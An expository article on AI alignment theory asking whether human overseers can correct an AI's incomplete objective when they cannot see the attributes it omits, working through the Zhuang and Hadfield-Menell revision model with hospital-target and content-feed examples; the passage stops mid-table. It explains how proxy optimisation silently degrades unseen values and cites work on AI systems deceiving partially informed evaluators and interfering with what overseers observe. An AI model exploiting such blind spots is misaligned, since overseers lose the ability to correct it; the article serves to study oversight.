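# Observability of omitted attributes as a formal requirement for human objective correction

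## Incomplete objectives, their revision, and what an overseer can see

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the quantity that a designer sets a system to increase, such as a reward function, score or target. Designers seldom include everything they want in it. A system that optimises an incomplete objective hard enough will usually increase what the objective covers and reduce what it leaves out. The standard remedy is to keep a person in charge who periodically checks the results and corrects the objective. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, have proved that this remedy works under certain conditions. One condition, often left unmentioned, is that the person can see what is happening to the attributes the objective omits.

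The problem is much older than AI and can arise in a hospital. Suppose a regional health manager pays a hospital's staff a bonus for short waiting times. She also cares whether patients stay well after they go home. The readmission rate, the share of patients who come back within 28 days, is a reasonable measure of that, but the bonus does not depend on it. Because beds are limited, the staff can shorten the queue by sending patients home a day or two early, and some of those patients return.

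### Attributes, proxies and revision

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) supplies useful terms. An attribute is a feature of the world that matters to the person in charge and whose level can rise or fall, such as short waits or lasting recovery. The proxy is the objective she hands over, which depends on only some of the attributes. The rest are omitted attributes ("unmentioned" in the paper). The overseer is the person who judges the results and may change the proxy. The agent is whoever or whatever acts on the proxy, a robot in the paper and the hospital's staff in the example. The model also has a resource constraint, so past some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. In the hospital, the limited resource is beds.

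An overseer may hand over a proxy she knows to be incomplete partly because the full list of what she cares about is too long to write down. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also point to the economics of incomplete contracts, where people who draft contracts make mistakes, find some terms hard to enforce, and run out of patience for thinking through every case. Some attributes are also hard to measure. A hospital can time how long patients wait, but they recover at home, after it has lost touch with them. Omitted attributes are therefore unlikely to be a random sample of what matters. They will tend to be the ones that are hard to measure, so they will generally still be hard to see when the overseer comes back to check on them.

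Goodhart's law describes the likely result. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The better-known wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. In the hospital example, the regularity is that well-run hospitals have short queues. Before the bonus, a short queue was decent evidence of good care. The bonus gives staff a reason to shorten the queue in any way they can, including ways that have nothing to do with good care, so a short queue becomes weaker evidence just when the manager starts to rely on it.

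Something similar appears in Graham Cookson's work on 161 English hospital trusts (the bodies that run public hospitals), as described by OHE, a British health-economics institute. Lower average waits went together with higher readmission rates, but also with larger patient-reported health gains. OHE's explanation is that some hospitals meet a waiting target by becoming more efficient and others by emptying beds too early. These are associations, and they do not prove that any given hospital discharged people early to meet a target. But if the explanation is even roughly right, the manager cannot tell from the length of the queue which kind of hospital she is paying.

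The obvious response to an incomplete objective is to revise it repeatedly. The overseer looks at what has happened so far, judges by her own preferences whether things are better, and then keeps the proxy, replaces it, or switches the agent off. Unless she switches it off, the agent continues under the chosen proxy until she looks again. A manager who notices that readmissions have climbed, for example, can add them to the bonus formula or suspend the bonus. In the formal version that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse, the human sees the whole state of the world at the start of each round, including the omitted attributes. Judging and revising can also go wrong, but both depend on the overseer first seeing what has happened.

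### Four grades of sight

How well the manager can look depends on what reaches her desk, and the possibilities differ a good deal.

In the best case, the overseer reads complete and accurate readmission records. This is full observation, meaning she knows the true level of every attribute. The bonus formula omits readmissions, but this does no lasting damage because she can amend the formula when the figures worsen.

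The overseer may instead see only complaints. Some patients who relapse write angry letters, but most do not, and many letters are about other things, such as the food. The number of complaints therefore depends on the readmission rate but is not enough to work it out, so she observes the rate only partially. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, describe a few health indicators, including waiting times, as "dials" that can be read directly. They describe more of them as "tin openers", which prompt an inquiry but cannot replace one, and say that no usable data exist for much of the clinical quality of care.

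In a third arrangement the manager sees only waiting times, the same number she rewards. England came close to this between 2001 and 2005, when the government published a rating of zero to three stars for each trust, and chief executives risked their jobs if their trusts failed on a small set of key targets. Bevan and Hood cite reported figures of about 67,000 patients waiting more than a year for a first planned admission in March 1998, and 24 in March 2005. They argue that when reported figures meet the targets, neither government nor public can tell which of four things has happened: all is well, measured services have improved at the expense of unmeasured ones, staff have met the letter of the target but defeated its purpose, or staff have missed the target and disguised the fact. *What's measured is what matters*, on the same regime, calls the underlying assumption synecdoche, taking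 a part for the whole.

Bristol's eye service met its target for new outpatients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and by one estimate at least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood do not generalise from this case. They had no evidence of similar neglect in response to the target for inpatient waits, and auditors' spot checks in 55 trusts found reporting errors too small to overturn the national trends. They also do not want the old queues back. But a regime that measures only waits would produce no evidence about unmeasured services whether or not they were neglected.

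The relationship between length of stay and readmissions seems to vary with the patients, so the manager needs the readmission figures themselves and can't infer them from the stays she sees with a rule such as "shorter stays mean more returns." *Hospital length of stay and 30-day readmissions in older people*, an Italian study spanning 20 years, found that stays shortened while readmissions became more frequent. It also cites earlier work in which readmissions fell over time alongside hospital admissions.

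The last arrangement looks like the first, in that readmission records exist and the manager reads them, but the staff whose bonus is at stake fill them in. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examines what can happen to such records. From 2009 New Zealand required that 95% of emergency patients be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. Hospital staff recorded the times, and no independent party verified them. Among patients with recorded stays of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should have a stay of exactly 360 minutes. At one of the four hospitals studied, the share peaked at 24% in 2011. Staff stopped the clock early and moved patients about to breach the limit into short-stay units. Tenbensel and colleagues attribute the heaviest gaming more to senior management's strategies than to the motives of individual front-line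 staff, and they date its growth to after the target had already delivered its real improvements.

Those were records of the rewarded quantity itself. If the same people keep a readmission log, they have a reason to manipulate it too once the manager starts using it to revise the objective, because its contents then affect the bonus. For example, a clerk can enter a returning patient as a new case.

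### Observation functions and beliefs

Two terms make these differences exact. An observation function determines which signal the overseer receives in each state of the world or, where chance plays a part, the probability of each signal in each state. With honest records, every readmission rate produces its own signal. If the manager sees only waits, and waits do not vary with readmissions, every readmission rate produces the same signal. A belief is the set of probabilities that the overseer assigns to the possible states after receiving the signal. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses both notions to study AI systems that learn from the judgements of people with partial views. In its model a person may form her belief by Bayes' rule, which is probability theory's rule for updating on evidence, but the results allow any belief, sensible or not.

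Here is the rule at work on complaints. Say that months come in two kinds: in a normal month 8 patients in 100 return, in a bad month 16. The manager knows how the bonus tempts the staff, and before she opens the post she puts the chance of a bad month at 25%. Many complaints arrive in 60% of bad months and in 20% of normal ones. Now take 100 months. Twenty-five are bad, and 15 of those bring many complaints. Seventy-five are normal, and 15 of those bring many complaints too. So when the mailbag is full, the chance that the month is bad is 15 in 30:

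P(bad | many) = (0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.75) = 0.5

When it is thin, the chance is 10 in 70, or about 14%. The complaints move her estimate from 25% up to 50% or down to 14%, but she isn't sure in either case.

Whether that is good enough depends on what she can do about it. Suppose a bad month does 8 units of harm to patients if she leaves the bonus alone, and a revision prevents that harm but causes 3 units through disruption and longer queues. With no information she expects 0.25 × 8 = 2 units of harm from leaving the bonus alone, which is less than 3, so she does nothing. A full mailbag raises the expected harm to 4, so she revises; after a thin one she does not. Over 100 months she makes 30 revisions at 3 units each and misses 10 bad months at 8 units each, an average of 1.7 units a month. With honest records she would revise only in the 25 bad months, an average of 0.75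 units a month.

### Garbling

One can, to some extent, rank signals without working out the consequences of each decision. Suppose one thermometer is accurate and another rounds to the nearest ten degrees Celsius. Anyone with the accurate thermometer can produce the second reading by rounding, but nobody can recover the accurate reading from the rounded one, because 36.8 and 39.5 both become 40 and a healthy patient looks the same as a feverish one. The rounded reading is a garbling of the exact one, meaning a signal that one can produce from another by deleting detail or adding noise. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines "less informative" in this way, with the proviso that whoever does the garbling must not need to know the true state.

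A 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell connects garbling to usefulness. As *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states it, one signal is a garbling of another if and only if every decision maker who updates by Bayes' rule does at least as well, on average, with the second signal as with the first, whatever the decision. The two signals can be equally useful for some decisions. For example, the rounded thermometer is adequate for telling whether a kettle has boiled.

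Each of the manager's poorer views is a garbling of honest records, but the poorer views can't always be ranked against one another. Suppose the staff enter four bad months in five as normal and never enter a normal month as bad, and the manager knows this rate. The table shows her average cost per month, in the same units, for a revision that costs 3 and for one that costs 5.

| What the manager sees | Revision costs 3 | Revision costs 5 |
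|---|---|---|
| Honest readmission records | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Complaints | 1.70 | 2.00 |
| Waiting times only | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Records kept by staff on the bonus | 1.75 | 1.85 |

When a small expected harm is enough to justify revision, complaints serve her slightly better than the doctored records do. When the threshold is high, complaints are worthless, because even a full mailbag leaves the expected harm at 4, which is too low to justify acting. The records are still useful in that case, because on the rare occasions when a bad month gets into the log, she knows the harm is real and large enough to act on.

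The last row depends on the manager knowing the rate. Emmons and colleagues prove more generally that a person who knows the policy of an assistant that can interfere with what she sees, or has an accurate prior over it, can still form well-calibrated, though less certain, beliefs. The log shows a normal month 95 times out of 100, and a manager who takes it at face value is then certain that all is well, when the chance of a bad month is 21%. Her costs in the table would stay the same, since at 21% she would not have acted anyway, but she would lose the doubt that might have led her to check.

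Some manipulation of a signal does not mislead its reader. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a model by Holmström in which an employee puts in extra effort that his manager cannot observe, to look more talented. In equilibrium she anticipates the extra effort and subtracts it, so her estimate of his talent is right. This works because the effort shifts every performance reading by the same amount. But when staff record a bad month as a normal one, both kinds of month produce the same signal, and the reader cannot tell them apart by subtracting.

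### Naming, seeing and inferring

An overseer with an incomplete proxy faces three easily confused questions: whether she can name the omitted attribute, whether she can see its level, and whether someone else, such as an AI system, can infer from her choices how much it matters to her. The manager can easily name readmissions, but that achieves little if she has no records of them, because a bonus for low readmissions has to be based on a figure. Conversely, someone who reads the full ward notes may spot a harm, such as a backlog of cancelled eye appointments, that she would never have thought to list beforehand.

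What people can observe also affects what their choices reveal about their values. When people see the outcomes they compare, and choose the better one more reliably the larger the gap, their choices determine the relative value of every outcome. Lang and colleagues take this result from earlier work and show that it can fail when people see only part of each outcome. In the hospital example, suppose the manager reads the complaints and then rates each month by the harm she expects. Her belief that the month is bad averages 36% in bad months and 21% in normal ones, a difference of one seventh. An AI system that learned her values from these ratings, assuming she had seen the true records, would conclude that she cares about readmissions about a seventh as much as she does. If she sees only waiting times, the difference falls to zero, and a manager who cares a great deal about readmissions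 gives the same ratings as one who does not care at all.

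## The revision model in which the overseer sees every attribute

In the model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2020, the overseer sees the exact level of every attribute at every moment so far. This is a better view than the hospital manager had even with complete and honest records. Their two main proofs show that a proxy nobody revises tends to produce bad outcomes for the overseer, and that an overseer who keeps revising the proxy can benefit from the same kind of agent. The model gives her a complete view through a single verb in the first step of a protocol, and most of the favorable results depend on it.

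### States, limits and a content feed

In the model, a state of the world s is a list of L numbers, one for the level of each attribute the overseer cares about. Her utility, U, is a continuous function of s that increases whenever one attribute increases and the others stay the same. A second function, R, measures how much of a shared resource a state uses (it is written C in the paper, but C will name an attribute here). R also increases with every attribute, and only states with R(s) ≤ 0 are feasible. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest level it can take.

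The overseer cannot change the world herself. She gives the agent a proxy that depends on J attributes, where J is smaller than L. The agent then moves the state continuously through feasible states, and it eventually raises the proxy as high as those states allow, or without bound if there is no upper limit. The overseer knows nothing else about the agent's behaviour, so the results about a fixed proxy have to hold for any path the agent takes.

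Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that chooses content for the users of an online platform. The designer cares about ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is the sum of the four levels. The sum of their squares may not exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designer puts A and B in the proxy.

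The paper describes the feed as starting in chronological or random order, with high diversity and well-being, but gives no starting levels. Suppose that it starts at (A, B, C, D) = (1, 1, 7, 7) and that every floor is 0. This uses the whole resource, since 1 + 1 + 49 + 49 = 100. Suppose also that the agent raises A and B by equal amounts and lowers C and D by equal amounts to free the resource it needs.

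| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy, A + B | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 6 | 18.81 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 12 | 19.48 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises from the first row to the last, while utility rises to 20 and then falls to 14.14, below its starting value. This happens because resource use grows with the square of an attribute's value. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the resource, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. At first, the agent gains a lot of revenue and engagement for a small loss of diversity and well-being, but after (5, 5, 5, 5) every further trade lowers utility. No feasible state has a utility above 20, because four numbers with a given sum of squares have the largest sum when they are equal. An agent that stopped at (5, 5, 5, 5) would have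 maximized its designers' utility, even though its proxy includes only half of the attributes they care about.

### A proxy that nobody revises

By Theorem 1, if the state converges to a limit, every omitted attribute is at its floor in that limit. The proof uses a swap that raises the proxy. Suppose the agent had settled at (5, 5, 5, 5). Lowering C from 5 to 4 frees 9 units of the resource, which lets the agent raise A from 5 to 5.83. The proxy rises by 0.83, so (5, 5, 5, 5) cannot be the limit. The swap lowers utility by 0.17, but utility does not affect the agent's choices. The agent can make a similar swap whenever C or D is above 0.

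Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and add that the end state need not be bad. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) uses the model to ask when maximising a proxy does harm, both in AI and elsewhere. Neth notes that the proof of Theorem 1 requires the proxy, but not utility, to increase in the attributes the proxy mentions. The theorem therefore covers a manager who does not value short queues in themselves and pays for them only because well-run hospitals tend to have them.

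Theorem 2 assumes that, for every level of utility u, the feasible states worth at least u form a compact set when the floors are ignored. This means the set is closed and bounded, so going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worth less than u. Under this assumption, for every proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that the agent brings utility down to u or below, however low u is.

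The proof extends the swap. On a bounded region, the proxy reaches its maximum at some state. From there, the agent can lower the omitted attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute the proxy includes. This raises the proxy, so the new state must lie outside the region, where utility is below u. An agent that keeps pushing the proxy towards its highest feasible value will therefore eventually leave the region. The converse also holds. If the condition fails for some u, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy and a path along which the agent raises that proxy as far as possible while utility keeps returning to u or above.

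The guarantee depends heavily on the floors. In a small example of Neth's, utility is x + y, both floors are 0, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. An agent that maximises x alone ends at about (4.25, 0). Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 for an overseer who began at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 for one who began at (2, 2), because y could fall by only 2 before reaching its floor. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although a proxy can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

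The content feed has a similar weakness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2, but it doesn't quite meet them. A sum of squares rises with an attribute only while the attribute is above 0, so the example fits the model's assumptions only if the floors are at 0 or higher, which limits the loss. If the floors were at −5, the agent would still leave C and D at 0, because a negative level uses up the resource just as a positive one does. The example therefore shows that a proxy can end up doing harm, but not that the harm can be unlimited.

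Neth's replacement for compactness, called Actual Balance, is easier to check. It requires that some omitted attribute starts above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the starting state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the agent eventually leaves the overseer worse off than if it had done nothing. The state (1, 1, 7, 7) narrowly fails the test, because with C at 0 the other three attributes could still reach 5.77 each, for a utility of 17.3, which is above the starting utility of 16. Utility still falls below 16, because the agent drives C and D to 0 together. A feed that began at (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) would pass.

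Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, similarly argue that when an agent pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, avoiding catastrophe requires limiting how capable the agent is. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, show that naming every attribute in the proxy is not enough to avoid bad outcomes. They study proxies that rise with every attribute the humans care about and differ from human utility only in how they trade one attribute against another. Suppose the set of feasible states is bounded and contains a state, worth η or less to the humans, in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Then some proxy of this kind leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to an outcome worth η or less.

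In the feed, (10, 0, 0, 0) is such a state, with a utility of 10. Some proxy that mentions all four attributes therefore does worse than the designers' proxy, which mentions two. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that the result shows that bad proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Still, an overseer whose proxy mentions every attribute would have reason to keep checking the attributes' levels.

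### Looking and revising

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the human intervene at regular intervals of length δ. Each round has three steps:

1. The human sees the state at every moment from the start until now, and chooses either a proxy or OFF.
2. The agent receives her choice. If it is OFF, the agent stops and the state stays as it is. If it is a proxy, the agent sets a course that raises this proxy towards its highest feasible value. If the proxy is the same as in the last round, so is the course.
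3. The state follows the course until the next round.

The state in step 1 is the full list of L numbers, and the human sees it without noise, delay or cost. The model also assumes that OFF works, and the paper notes that the agent must not hinder her from changing the proxy.

An overseer may well be able to observe an attribute that she left out only because the full list was too long to write. It is much harder to assume that she can observe community well-being, which the designers left out because it is extremely hard to measure.

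Seeing every attribute does not help the overseer if she knows nothing else about the agent. Proposition 3 states that if she judges each policy by its worst possible outcome, her best policy is to send OFF at once, for a gain of zero. The proof describes an agent that raises a mentioned attribute at a small speed ε and lowers an omitted one at speed 1/ε. The proxy rises, as it should, but however short the interval between looks, utility drops before she looks again if ε is small enough. In the feed, the agent could take C and D from 7 to 0 between two looks and raise A from 1 to 1.01. Utility would fall from 16 to 2.01, and she would see the drop only after it had happened.

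Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell respond by assuming that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as its gains on the proxy require. More exactly, it moves to a feasible state only if no other feasible state scores at least as high on the proxy, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less. Such an agent could go from (1, 1, 7, 7) to (5, 5, 5, 5), but not to (5, 5, 3, 3), which has the same proxy value but less diversity and well-being. Maximizing the proxy does not require efficiency, so efficiency has to come from something else, such as the way the resource works.

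### Sensitivity and the choice of proxy

With an efficient agent, the overseer can do well if she picks the right attributes for the proxy, and she picks them by sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility gained by raising it, per unit of the shared resource this uses:

sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂R/∂s_i)

Here s_i is the level of attribute i, and ∂U/∂s_i and ∂R/∂s_i are the rates at which utility and resource use rise with that level. In the feed, ∂U/∂s_i is 1 and ∂R/∂s_i is 2s_i, so an attribute at level 7 has a sensitivity of 1/14 and an attribute at level 1 has a sensitivity of 1/2. Sensitivity also explains the fixed proxy's decline. By Proposition 1, compactness holds if U and R are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, ∂R/∂s_i always stays above some positive number, and sensitivities never increase with an attribute's level and tend to zero.

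Theorem 3 assumes that U and R are smooth, with diminishing returns in U and rising costs in R. The overseer ranks all L attributes by sensitivity in the current state and puts the top J in the proxy, provided there is no tie at the cut-off. The proxy is U with the omitted attributes held at their current levels. Within some neighbourhood of the current state, any efficient move that raises the proxy then also raises utility.

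The reason is that an efficient agent never raises an omitted attribute, and it spends any resource it frees on the mentioned ones. Let α be a number below the sensitivity of every mentioned attribute and above that of every omitted one. For each unit of resource the agent moves, the overseer loses less than α and gains more than α. In the opening state of the feed, she loses about 0.07 and gains about 0.5 per unit. These are rates at a point, and the curvature of U and R introduces an error that grows with the square of the distance moved. The net gain grows in proportion to the distance, so it exceeds the error over a short enough distance.

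Proposition 4 covers a sequence of such moves. If the agent's top speed multiplied by the interval δ is small enough to keep it within the neighbourhood, utility improves from one observation to the next, and the overseer then ranks the attributes again. Hadfield-Menell described the condition informally in a podcast interview, Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, saying that proxies can supply local directions of improvement if one can update them "fast enough".

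How quickly the overseer must respond changes along the way. The last column below shows how far A and B can each rise on the even route before utility falls below its value when the overseer last looked.

| State at the look | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C and D | Safe rise in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 0.500 | 0.071 | 6.00 |
| (3, 3, 6.40, 6.40) | 0.167 | 0.078 | 3.40 |
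| (4.9, 4.9, 5.10, 5.10) | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.20 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74) | 0.083 | 0.134 | 0 |

An overseer who sees all four levels starts with A + B as the proxy. She checks more often as the sensitivities get closer, and sends OFF when they are equal, at which point utility is 20. If she checks late and finds the feed at (6, 6, 3.74, 3.74), the ranking of the sensitivities has reversed, and she can switch the proxy to C + D, which makes the agent retrace its path. An overseer who saw only A and B would see both rise throughout.

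The guarantee can stop applying well short of the best state. Suppose J is still 2 and the feed is at (2, 2, 2, 9.38), with a utility of 15.38. Three attributes tie for the highest sensitivity, so no two have strictly higher sensitivity than the rest. Theorem 3 therefore does not apply, although a utility of 20 is still possible.

### Where the overseer relies on sight

The overseer must first rank the attributes by sensitivity, including the omitted ones, because otherwise she cannot tell which belong in the proxy. The sensitivity of C is 1 divided by twice the level of C, so she cannot compute it without knowing that level. If U and R are both linear, sensitivities are constant and she could rank the attributes just once. Theorem 2 does not guarantee damage in that case, however, because with two or more attributes, the set of states that satisfy one linear limit on resource use and one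 linear minimum for utility is always unbounded and therefore not compact. So where the theorem makes revision necessary, at least one of the two functions is nonlinear, and sensitivities will generally change as the levels change.

She uses the omitted levels again when she writes the proxy. The proxy is U(s_J, s_K), where s_J denotes the levels of the mentioned attributes and s_K the levels of the omitted ones, frozen at their current values. Proposition 4 in the paper misprints s_K as s_J, which would leave the omitted levels out of the proxy, and the paper's supplement, *Avoiding the Midas Touch* (2020), has the same misprint. Theorem 3 and Proposition 5 have the correct subscript.

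The overseer can lose this use of sight without harm when utility is a sum. In the opening state of the feed, the proxy is A + B + 14, and the constant 14 doesn't affect what the agent does. Suppose instead that engagement is worth more in a healthy community, so that utility is A + C + (B × D)/5. A unit of B is then worth 1.4 units of A when D is 7, but only 0.4 when D is 2. If D has fallen without the overseer's knowledge, her proxy will give B the wrong weight relative to A, and these are the two attributes the agent is pursuing.

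The overseer also has to decide when to change the proxy or stop, and how long she can safely leave the agent alone. In the second table, the safe rise shrinks from 6 to 0.20 as C and D fall from 7 to 5.10, so it depends on the omitted levels as much as on the mentioned ones. Seeing every level would also let her check whether the agent is efficient. In the feed example, if the squares of the levels added up to less than 100, some of the resource taken from diversity or well-being would be unused.

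### Holding the omitted attributes still

By Proposition 2, if the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, and the proxy is U with those levels filled in, the proxy equals utility in every state the agent can reach. Any gain on the proxy is then an equal gain in utility, so the overseer can let the agent run without observing the attributes again. She needs the starting levels only once, to write the proxy, and doesn't need them at all if utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute.

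Because the unmentioned attributes C and D stay fixed, the agent can only use spare resource or trade the mentioned attributes, A and B, against each other. At (1, 1, 7, 7) there is no spare resource and A + B is already at its maximum of 2, so the agent cannot raise utility. At (1, 1, 6, 6), 26 units are unused, so it could raise A and B to 3.74 each, which would increase utility from 14 to 19.48.

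Someone still has to make sure that the omitted attributes do not change, so the overseer's burden has moved to the agent, or to whatever restrains it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that it is difficult to require this of an agent when the set of attributes is large and unknown. Neth adds that it may be impossible for attributes nobody can measure. A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper also pointed out that the world may change on its own. If the height of a growing tree is among the omitted attributes, an agent that must hold it constant will have to keep cutting the tree. The exception therefore suits an environment in which only the agent changes anything.

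Proposition 5 shows that combining this kind of agent with regular revision reaches the best possible state, which Proposition 4 does not guarantee. In each round the proxy consists of the most and least sensitive attributes, and the others stay fixed. The feed that was stuck at (2, 2, 2, 9.38) reaches that state in three rounds. In the first round, the agent evens out A and D at 6.78 each, and utility rises from 15.38 to 17.56. In the second, A and B both go to 5, and utility reaches 18.78. In the third, C and D go from 2 and 6.78 to 5 each, and utility reaches 20.

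In the proof, utility converges because it never falls from one round to the next. At the limit, all sensitivities must be equal and the resource fully used, since otherwise some pair of attributes would allow a further gain. Given diminishing returns in U and rising costs in R, a state with those two properties is optimal. But choosing the pair in each round requires ranking all L attributes again, so the overseer still needs to know the level of every one.

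### Objections to the human in the model

The four NeurIPS reviewers of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper had several doubts about its model of the human. Reviewer 2 saw no connection with established models of human choice and no justification for a utility function that is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Reviewer 2 also thought nobody could specify such a model for a realistic problem, because any such problem has millions of states. Reviewer 4 doubted that a function from a fixed list of real numbers to a single value can represent human preferences at all, since broad tasks call for qualitative objectives, objectives that are only partly ordered, or several objectives at once.

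Reviewer 1 was more concerned with the mathematics. The reviewer thought the results depend heavily on the assumptions that everything increases in every attribute, and that Proposition 4 is roughly gradient descent, the standard method of improving a function by taking many small steps in a locally good direction. The meta-reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell noted these concerns but still favoured the paper because it put "accepted lore" into formal terms.

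Reviewer 3, who raised the growing tree, came closest to asking whether the overseer can observe every attribute. The reviewer objected that the overseer must know both U and R to rank sensitivities, and that people often do not know which attributes their own utility is most sensitive to. If U were available, the reviewer added, the designers could simply use it as the proxy. A partial answer is that the model limits how many attributes the agent's objective can contain, and an overseer might be able to judge every attribute while handing over only a few at a time. Still, the objection concerned what the overseer must know about her own values and the limits of the world. None of the four reviewers asked how she observes the attributes' levels. Reviewer 4 used the word "observable", but about what the agent can observe.

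Neth objects that revising the proxy by sensitivity assumes the overseer can measure every attribute, since different attributes will belong in the proxy in different states. But an overseer who can measure everything may have little need of a proxy.

Neth's alternative requires the overseer to observe much less. She constructs the best proxy she can, lets the agent optimise it, and stops when things start to get worse overall. Then she looks for a better proxy and tries again. She does not need the level of any omitted attribute, only a sense of whether utility is rising or falling. In the feed, she would stop just past 20, so the first round would go almost as well as it would under full observation. But she would then know only that things had got worse, not that C and D are the attributes to add to the next proxy. The rule also does not guarantee any gain over the starting state, because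 utility may fall as soon as the agent begins.

Neth admits that it is hard to know even whether utility is rising or falling when utility depends on things nobody can measure. The effects of optimisation may arrive late, and other causes may produce the same decline. A platform's community might take a year to deteriorate, by which time the agent could be close to (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). A bitter election might also damage the community just as much, even if the feed played no part.

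## The same model when the overseer sees only the proxy

Suppose the overseer cannot even sense overall improvement, which Neth's stopping rule relies on. She sees the content feed's ad revenue (A) and engagement quality (B), the two attributes in the proxy, but not its content diversity (C) or community well-being (D). The rest of the model stays the same. She knows her own utility function, the agent is efficient, OFF works, and the feed started at (1, 1, 7, 7).

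Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not analyse this case. They suggest further work on uncertain preferences, limits on human rationality, combining several people's preferences, and the communication channel between human and agent. There appears to be no published extension of their revision theorems to partial observation. The calculations below about the feed are therefore original, though they use the paper's definitions.

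The nearest published remark is Lang and colleagues' point that a reward function might leave out an attribute because it is based on a belief formed from limited information. The platform's designers may have left well-being out of the proxy for the same reason that the overseer can't check it later.

### Three feeds that look alike

Suppose the agent has raised A and B from 1 to 5. They use 50 of the 100 units of resource, which leaves 50 for C and D. An efficient agent can divide the loss between C and D in many ways. Each state below is efficient because, with A and B at 5, the agent cannot leave C higher without leaving D lower.

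| State (A, B, C, D) | Utility | Sensitivity of A and B | Sensitivity of C | Sensitivity of D | Right revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | Send OFF |
| (5, 5, 7, 1) | 18 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.500 | Add D to the proxy |
| (5, 5, 1, 7) | 18 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.071 | Add C to the proxy |

The overseer reads A = 5 and B = 5 in all three cases. Her earlier readings don't help her tell the cases apart, because A and B can rise from 1 to 5 along the same path whether the rise comes from lowering C, D, or both.

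Suppose she may now put three attributes in the proxy, but including an attribute does not let her observe its value. (With only two, A and B would tie for second place behind D or C, and Theorem 3 would not apply.) If the feed is really at (5, 5, 7, 1) and she guesses correctly, the new proxy is A + B + D. The agent can then lower C, the omitted attribute, from 7 to 6, which frees 13 units, enough to raise D from 1 to 3.74. Utility rises from 18 to 19.74. If she guesses wrongly, the proxy is A + B + C. The agent can then lower D from 1 to 0, which frees one unit, enough to raise A from 5 to 5.10, and utility falls to 17.10.

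Even if she guesses correctly, she has to stop the agent at the right time. If she never revises again, the agent with the proxy A + B + D will eventually drive C to 0 and even out the other three at 5.77, and the agent with A + B + C will do the same to D. Either way, utility ends at 17.32, less than if she had stopped at 18. With the correct proxy, the best moment to stop is when C and D meet at 5, but A and B can stay at 5 until then, so she can't tell from her screen when that happens.

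The argument doesn't depend on the feed. Let O(s) be her signal in state s, and let a rule be any function from signals to revisions. Suppose O(s) = O(s′), and no revision is right in both s and s′. Her rule gives the same revision in both states, so it is wrong in at least one. If she randomizes, her chances of being right in s and in s′ add up to at most 1, so in one of them she is right at most half the time. For the three feeds above, there is always one in which she is right at most a third of the time. More computing power or more careful reasoning would not change this. With a good prior that agents usually take from well-being, she would add D and usually be right, but she would still be wrong whenever the agent had taken from diversity.

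### What the resource limit gives away

The argument requires two states that look alike but need different revisions. The second requirement can fail, because the overseer can infer something about C and D from A and B if she knows the resource limit and that the feed uses all of it.

If D were the only attribute she couldn't see, she could calculate it. With A = B = 5 and C = 7, the squares of the visible levels add up to 99, so D must be 1. But when D is low, a small measurement error changes the result a lot. If her reading of C could be off by up to 0.05 in either direction, D could be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.30. If the feed does not use the whole resource, she learns only the highest level that D could have.

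With C and D both hidden, the overseer learns the sum of their squares but not how much each contributes. She also knows that neither is above 7, because an efficient agent never raises an omitted attribute. The table shows which values of C and D remain possible as A and B rise together.

| A and B | Most unequal C and D | Equal C and D | Utility | Right proxy of two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
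| 3 | 7 and 5.74 | 6.40 each | 18.74 to 18.81 | A + B |
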